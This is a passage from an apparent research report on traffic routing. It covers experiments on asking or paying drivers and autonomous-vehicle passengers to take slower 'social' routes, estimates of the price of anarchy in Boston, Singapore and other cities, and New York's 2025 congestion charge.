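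The stakes in these experiments were small. In Hartman's experiment, a minute of travel was worth 20 cents, and people earned about $12 to $15 for an hour. Most of the other experiments used students. The results on Braess's network were similar in the United States, Hong Kong and Japan, so the habits of one country's students are unlikely to explain them. It is less clear how quickly a city would reach an equilibrium. Sixty rounds correspond to about three months of commuting on unchanging roads with the same drivers. Every player in Hartman's experiment valued a minute equally, which made it much easier to choose the right toll.

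### Asking drivers to take a slower route

A "social" route takes the driver longer but reduces congestion for others. In early 2017, 28 commuters in Enschede, in the Netherlands, installed an app that sent them route advice before they left for work. For five weeks it recommended a social route on two working days a week and their usual route on the others. The detours took roughly 2 to 7 minutes. Before the experiment, 22 of the commuters had said what they would do if advised to take a social route. Another 211 people answered an online questionnaire about an imaginary 28-minute commute with a detour of 3 or 7 minutes.

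| | Number of answers or trips | Took the social route |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, similar messages | 163 answers | 57% |
| Field participants' stated intentions | 22 answers | 41% |
| Observed trips, social route advised | 116 trips | 31% |
| Observed trips, usual route advised | 153 trips | 3% |

The last two rows suggest that the advice had an effect, since the commuters rarely took the social route without it. They also took it less often than the questionnaire suggested. The field participants' own stated intentions predicted their choices better. Those who had said they would take the detour did so 56% of the time, and the others 17%.

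In the questionnaire, people were least willing to take the detour when the message was a bare recommendation. They were more willing if it explained why the detour would help, said how many others were taking it, or presented the social route first and stressed its advantages. They were also more willing to take the detour to reduce congestion than to improve safety or cut emissions. On the road, there was no clear difference between a bare recommendation and an explanation, but a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 28 people.

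The same caution applies to the length of the detour, which had no clear effect on the observed trips. Only 3 of the 13 people who explained why they ignored the advice said the detour was too long. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, or doubted that their choice would make a difference. That doubt was reasonable, since a few dozen commuters cannot noticeably reduce a city's congestion.

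Other research does find that longer detours put people off. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies with this result. In one of these, *Give and take*, Szep, van den Berg and colleagues (2023) asked travellers whether they would join a hypothetical social routing scheme. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* describes a survey based on routes in a real network. Willingness to take the social route also fell as the detour grew, but an explicit message advising that route helped when the goal was to reduce congestion.

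A much larger trial in Amsterdam had about 20,000 participants. According to *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*, drivers followed 50% of the advice they received during a trip. This advice was meant to spread traffic over several routes, so some of it may have added little or no time to the driver's trip. The 50% is therefore not directly comparable with the 31% in Enschede, where commuters followed 88% of the advice to take their usual route.

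### Paying AV passengers to take slower routes

An AV service could charge less for slower routes instead of appealing to its passengers' goodwill. In *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019), the attraction of a ride to a passenger is

−(ω₁ · travel time + ω₂ · price)

where the weights ω₁ and ω₂ differ from person to person. The ratio ω₁/ω₂ is the value of time in money. For someone who values a minute at $0.50, a ride that takes ten minutes longer has to be $5 cheaper to be equally attractive. A third number describes how willing the person is to walk instead. In the model, people usually choose the most attractive option but sometimes choose another.

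The researchers estimated these numbers for 21 people aged 19 to 60 in the United States, Turkey, Brazil and Singapore. Each person answered 40 questions by choosing either walking or one of four rides with different times and prices. An algorithm chose the questions whose answers would reveal most about that person's preferences.

Bıyık and colleagues used the estimates to predict how many passengers would choose each route at any set of prices. For five simulated road networks, they looked for prices that would keep trips short, serve many passengers and earn the operator at least a minimum profit. All passengers saw the same prices. The same 21 people then chose a ride or a walk on each network. The researchers divided the simulated AVs among the roads to match these choices, and simulated human drivers took the quickest remaining routes. The table gives average travel times in minutes.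 The last column shows the best selfish equilibrium with the same amount of traffic.

| Network | Predicted with prices | With people's actual choices | All vehicles selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Prices cut travel times by almost half or more on three networks, and by about 5% on the other two. The large savings depend on a traffic model in which roads can jam. The people in the study influenced only how the AVs were divided among the roads.

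On the first network, the trips were short and most people preferred to walk. The service carried far fewer passengers than predicted and earned about a third of the expected profit. Travel times were shorter than predicted, partly because there was less traffic.

*Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example with simulated passengers. When prices kept almost all of them, the average trip took 111 seconds, compared with 126 in the best selfish equilibrium. When the planner gave less weight to the number of trips, the average fell to 90 seconds, but the service lost about 97% of its potential passengers. A city that judged such a service only by average travel time would therefore reward it for losing passengers.

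Participants made all of these choices on a screen, and none had to ride in the slower car. The Enschede results suggest that people may overstate their willingness to accept a slower ride. If they do, a real service would need bigger discounts.

### From choosing a route to choosing a car

Drivers can ignore social advice on any trip, but an AV with an altruistic objective takes the slower route whenever that reduces total travel time, and its passenger may not notice a detour of a few minutes. This solves the compliance problem within a trip, but the passenger can still buy a different car, book a different service or, if the software allows it, switch to selfish routing.

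Yi and Wei leave this decision out of their model by assuming that all AVs are altruistic. Bıyık and colleagues partly include it in their 2021 paper through a "flexibility profile", which gives the share of AV passengers who would refuse a route that takes a given multiple of the quickest route's time. Compliance experiments give rough estimates of points on this profile. For example, a 7-minute detour on a 28-minute commute corresponds to a multiple of 1.25.

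Suppose AVs make up half the traffic on Pigou's roads, and 31% of their passengers accept altruistic routing while the rest choose the selfish setting. About 16% of all vehicles are then altruistic, and the average trip takes 52 minutes, compared with 45 if every AV were altruistic and 60 if none were. Less than a third of the AVs would provide about half the benefit. The detour would add about 9 minutes to their passengers' trips, somewhat more than in Enschede, so fewer than 31% might accept it.

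These experiments did not test whether people would commit in advance. The Enschede commuters could refuse each detour, and the 21 people in the pricing study chose one ride at a time. Someone buying a car might object more strongly to years of slower trips, or might mind a few extra minutes less because they could read on the way. An operator could make the offer more attractive with discounts or, as the Enschede app did, by sharing out the detours so that nobody gets one every day.

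A regulator could instead require the same objective for all AVs, so that passengers could not get a quicker trip by changing services. The votes in Japan suggest that people may support a restriction on everyone even if they would not limit themselves if others did not, at least when everyone benefits. But a rule for AVs would not apply to people who drive themselves, and some passengers might go back to driving for a quicker trip.

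## Measurements from cities and from road pricing

The most realistic estimates for real cities suggest that perfect routing would shorten the average morning commute by 5% to 8%, or one to three minutes. Other researchers have published much higher figures, mainly because they made different assumptions about trips and roads. New York's congestion charge provides evidence of how drivers actually behave, but a charge for entering a zone mainly reduces the number of car trips, so its effects show little about how the remaining drivers choose their routes.

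### Estimating the price of anarchy from traffic data

Researchers cannot observe a city at its system optimum, so they cannot measure the price of anarchy directly. Instead, they calculate the user equilibrium and the system optimum from a model, which needs a road map, the number of trips between each pair of places, and a travel-time function for each road.

Maps are easy to get, but trips and travel-time functions are not. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, inferred both from speed data for eastern Massachusetts. The data give the average speed on more than 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012. The method has five steps:

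1. Convert the speeds into traffic flows with a standard formula.
2. Estimate how many trips between each pair of places would produce these flows.
3. Assume that the flows are a user equilibrium, and find the travel-time function that makes this as nearly true as possible. If two routes between the same places both carry traffic, for instance, the function should give them similar travel times.
4. Adjust the trips until the calculated equilibrium resembles the observed flows.
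5. Calculate the system optimum for those trips, and divide the total travel time of the observed flows by the total at the optimum.

Step 3 assumes that drivers are in equilibrium, so the method cannot test whether they are. Zhang and colleagues did try that step on a standard model of Anaheim, California, whose travel-time function they already knew, and they recovered the function closely.

In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González (2016) estimated trips from at least three weeks of mobile phone records in each of five urban areas. They used the records to work out where people lived and worked, scaled the results up to the whole population with census data, and then calculated traffic in the morning peak.

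In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) picked two points in each city and tried different amounts of traffic between them to find the amount at which selfish routing wasted the most time. They did not estimate trips.

### Three results for Boston

All three teams studied Boston or the region around it, and their results differ widely:

| Study | Roads | Trips | Period | Price of anarchy |
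|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çolak and colleagues | Network from OpenStreetMap | Inferred from phone records | Morning peak hour | 1.05 |
| Youn and colleagues | 246 stretches of main road | All from Harvard Square to Boston Common | Amount of traffic with the highest ratio | 1.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 258 stretches of highway | Inferred from speeds | Evening peak, April 2012 | about 1.5 |

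The ratio of 1.30 occurs when 10,000 vehicles an hour drive from Harvard Square to Boston Common with no other traffic on the roads. By the same method, the highest ratio is 1.24 in London, between Borough and Farringdon underground stations, and 1.28 in New York, between Washington Market Park and the Queens Midtown Tunnel. Youn and colleagues consider 10,000 vehicles an hour quite realistic for Boston, though the assumption that they all make the same trip is less realistic.

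They also used a very steep travel-time function, with tenth powers that other researchers had fitted to data. On a road with 25% more traffic than its capacity, a trip takes 2.9 times as long as on an empty road, compared with 1.4 times under the standard Bureau of Public Roads function. Misplaced vehicles therefore add much more delay in this model.

The average of 1.5 for eastern Massachusetts covers all 30 days of April, and Zhang and colleagues found about the same average on three highway networks of different sizes. On the middle-sized network, however, the daily ratios range from close to 1 to above 2.2, which is more than the theoretical maximum of 2.15 for fourth powers. The fitted functions may be steeper than that, but it would be surprising if ordinary highways came so close to the worst case. The daily ratios on this network also show no obvious correlation with those on the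 largest network, which contains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra routes in the larger network, but errors in the estimates could also explain it.

Step 5 may introduce error because it compares observed traffic with an optimum for estimated trips. If the observed traffic does not match the estimated trips, the ratio is wrong even where routing makes no difference. Suppose there is only one road, so the true ratio is 1, and the estimated trips would fill it exactly to capacity. If the observed flow is 10% higher, the standard function gives a ratio of 1.17. Çolak and Youn and their co-authors avoid this problem by calculating both totals for the same trips. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are estimates and name the conversion from speeds to flows as one of the approximations.

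I would therefore put the most trust in the figure of 1.05 for Boston as a whole, although it too comes from a model.

 

Youn and colleagues also tested what would happen if a city closed one street at a time. Most closures slowed selfish traffic, but closing any one of six stretches of road in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York made that city's traffic faster. Braess's paradox may therefore occur on real street maps. But the list of streets depends on where trips start and end, so a city could not act on it without knowing the trips people actually make.

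### What commuters in five cities would gain

The results from phone records are average trip times in minutes. The price of anarchy in the table is the average under selfish routing divided by the average under optimal routing.

| City | Empty roads | Selfish routing | System optimum | Price of anarchy | Share of delay due to selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% |
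| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% |

Most of the delay from congestion would remain even if every driver were altruistic. In Rio, congestion adds 14.1 minutes to the average trip, and perfect routing would remove only 2.6 of those minutes. The rest is due to the number of cars on the roads. Çolak and colleagues point out that most drivers would not notice the saving, because weather, events and traffic lights change their travel times by more than that from day to day.

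Some people's travel times would change by more than the average. Tens of thousands of vehicles would save about ten minutes, while others would take longer than before. In all five cities, more drivers would save time than lose it.

Çolak and colleagues also calculated what happens if all drivers give the same social weight β to other people's delay. A modest weight achieves a large part of the possible saving, especially in Rio and the Bay Area, the two most congested places. A weight of 0.1 also spreads the gains and losses more evenly than a weight of 1. Total travel time keeps falling as the weight rises, unlike in the simulations of Ingolstadt. However, the vehicles in those simulations had to learn their routes, whereas here a computer calculates the equilibrium directly. Because the calculation gives human drivers this weight too, it does not show what a city would gain if only its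 AVs were altruistic.

The researchers checked their travel times against those of an online map service for the 2,000 busiest pairs of places in each city, and the model's trips were too slow overall. Çolak and colleagues suggest that real drivers may choose routes somewhere between the user equilibrium and the system optimum. That could explain only a small error, because the optimum is only 5% to 8% faster. If the model has too many cars on the road, it probably overstates the minutes that better routing would save.

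### Recorded trips in Singapore

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, researchers in Singapore, avoided modelling the road network by comparing recorded trips with the quickest times from Google's route planner. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), they used data from thousands of students who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds, and compared the students' morning trips to school with Google's times in heavy and light traffic. In *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), they used only best-case times and, unlike in the first paper, excluded waiting at stops from the best-case public transport times.

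| Recorded time divided by | All students | Cars | Public transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's time in heavy traffic | 1.11 | 1.40 | about 1 |
| Google's time in light traffic | 1.22 | 1.94 | about 1 |
| Best-case time, without waiting at stops | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

No routing can make a trip faster than it would be on empty roads, so the car figure of 1.86 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy for these trips. The true value is probably much lower. The same calculation for the five cities above gives limits from 1.26 in Porto, where the price of anarchy is 1.06, to 1.68 in Rio, where it is 1.08. If selfish routing caused the same share of the delay in Singapore as in those cities, Singapore's price of anarchy for cars would be about 1.08 to 1.15.

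Monnot and colleagues treat the heavy-traffic figure as a lower limit, but this is harder to justify. If every driver took the quickest route available in the day's traffic, recorded times would equal Google's and the ratio would be 1, no matter how much time selfish routing wasted. A ratio of 1.40 must therefore reflect something else, such as drivers taking slower routes, stops on the way, or errors in Google's times.

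The sensor data are more useful as a test of whether drivers behave as the theory assumes. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. Monnot and colleagues also compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within 20 minutes of each other, and travelled to the same school by the same means. Those who were not the fastest in their group took on average 6 minutes longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Some of this gap comes from small differences in starting point and departure time, and the figure includes public transport. Even so, the gap suggests that people settle into habits without finding the quickest route, as the human drivers do in several of the simulations where selfish AVs gained time.

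### Why most estimates are far below the theoretical maximum

In a worst-case network, the price of anarchy reaches its maximum only at a particular level of traffic. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier studies of real networks, in which the price of anarchy rises and falls in spikes as traffic grows, stays far below the theoretical limits, and returns to 1 in heavy congestion. A city has thousands of pairs of origins and destinations, which are unlikely to all reach their worst point in the same hour. This may be why Youn and colleagues, who chose one pair and searched for its worst point, found a higher price of anarchy than Çolak and colleagues found for whole cities.

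Real alternative routes are also more alike than Pigou's two roads, so Benita and colleagues could lower the limit on the price of anarchy for fourth-power functions to 1.70. The limit falls to 1.52 if drivers consider only routes that would take at most 50% longer than the quickest on empty roads.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a cost in the model. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies tolls to a model of Zurich with 525 stretches of road and 14,178 trips.

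As the toll increases, the price of anarchy tends to rise and then fall. The toll at which it peaks depends on how the researchers weigh one group's losses against another's gains, so two planners with the same traffic data could disagree about which toll is best.

### New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most drivers up to $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, except on some major roads along the edge. The peak charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*, an article on the local news site 6sqft.

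The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the public body behind the official figures, published first-year results in January 2026. In MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), it reports 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone, a fall of 11%. That is about 73,000 a day. The other main results are:

| Measure | Change in the first year |
|---|---|
| Speed at crossings into and out of the zone, morning rush hour | 23% faster on average |
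| Holland Tunnel | 51% faster |
| Brooklyn Bridge | 15% faster |
| All traffic inside the zone, weekdays | 4% faster |
| All traffic inside the zone, weekends | 6.2% faster |
| Buses inside the zone, to November | 3% faster |

The crossing speeds come from 6sqft. The speeds for all traffic inside the zone come from *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*, which cites an MTA report. The bus speeds come from *Congestion pricing one year later*, an index by the Regional Plan Association, a planning organisation. The index also reports an 11% fall in vehicles entering the zone.

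Speeds rose by 23% at the crossings, which cuts the time over the same distance by 19%, but by only 4% on the streets inside the zone, which cuts it by just under 4%. A driver who spends ten minutes at a crossing and twenty inside the zone would save about two minutes at the crossing and less than one inside. This fits the general pattern that a small reduction in traffic helps most where a road is close to capacity.

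These comparisons over time include the effects of anything else that changed in the city between the two years. They also leave out what happened to drivers who stayed out of the zone. Some may have taken the subway, where ridership rose 7%, and others may have driven elsewhere, travelled at another time or stayed at home. A measure of total travel time would have to include the trips of those who drove around the zone.

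### Fewer trips or better routes

A marginal-cost toll varies from road to road because delay does. A charge for entering a zone is the same whichever street a driver takes inside it, so it gives drivers a reason to stay out or go around, but not to choose a less crowded street once they are in.

On Pigou's roads, such a charge can shorten trips without improving anyone's choice of route. Suppose a city charges the same amount on both roads and 11% of the drivers stop driving. The rest all still take the narrow road, which now takes 53.4 minutes instead of 60, so each saves 6.6 minutes. Better routing could save a further 10 minutes per driver, but the charge doesn't improve routing.

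For real cities, Çolak and colleagues cite an estimate that removing a carefully chosen 1% of trips could cut travel times by 18%, more than they expect from perfect routing of all existing trips. New York's results are therefore good evidence that drivers respond to prices, but weak evidence about routing objectives. A better test would take trips that could go either through the zone or around it, and compare travel times on both routes before and after the charge.

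The effect of a charge on robotaxis and other hired cars depends on what is charged. A charge per entry costs little for a car that stays inside the zone all day, however much it delays other vehicles there. A charge per passenger trip would apply when the car carries passengers but not when it drives empty. Neither charge affects which streets the car takes within the zone. Even a toll that varied by road would influence an AV's route only if its routing objective included money rather than travel time alone.

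### What navigation services and robotaxi fleets optimise

Navigation apps already choose routes for many human drivers, so their effects suggest how AVs with similar software might affect traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulates drivers in three cities who follow advice from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox or TomTom. With all four services, traffic concentrates on fewer roads as more drivers follow the advice. We would expect this if each driver gets a route that is quick for that driver, and many drivers get the same one. A planner might also want more traffic on the main roads, so the concentration does not prove that the routing is wasteful. In light traffic, the advice lowered carbon dioxide emissions.

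Drivers who follow an app may also save time over drivers who rely on habit. The same study cites a Google simulation in which the company's routing cut travel times in Salt Lake City by an average of 6.5%. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, a review, describes a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics in which drivers' usual routes took up to 7% longer than either selfish or altruistic routes. These savings are about as large as the gap between selfish and optimal routing in the five cities. If people drive mostly by habit, software that finds each of them a quicker route could provide much of the available benefit. According to the review, it is unclear how much altruistic routing would add.

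Some projects do aim to reduce total travel time. The review mentions SOCRATES 2.0, a European consortium of public and private organisations whose plans for the Amsterdam region included route guidance to optimise traffic across the network. Zhang and colleagues explain that an ordinary navigation app could do this by searching for the best route as it does now, but using each road's marginal cost instead of its travel time.

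Outsiders cannot easily tell which objective a routing service or a robotaxi fleet uses. On many trips, the quickest route for the vehicle also adds the least to total travel time. A robotaxi that takes a slower route may be sparing other drivers a delay, but it may also be avoiding a toll or a difficult turn, or heading towards its next customer. A company that promises "the best route" does not reveal its objective unless it also specifies whose time the software counts and with what weight.

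Whether a small fleet's vehicles follow selfish or fleet objectives hardly matters to other drivers, because the fleet objective weights the delay a vehicle causes on a road by the fleet's share of the traffic there. At a share of 2%, a minute of total delay to traffic counts as much as 1.2 seconds of the vehicle's own time. Other drivers would notice a difference only if the operator had a much larger share of the traffic or also counted the time of people outside its fleet.
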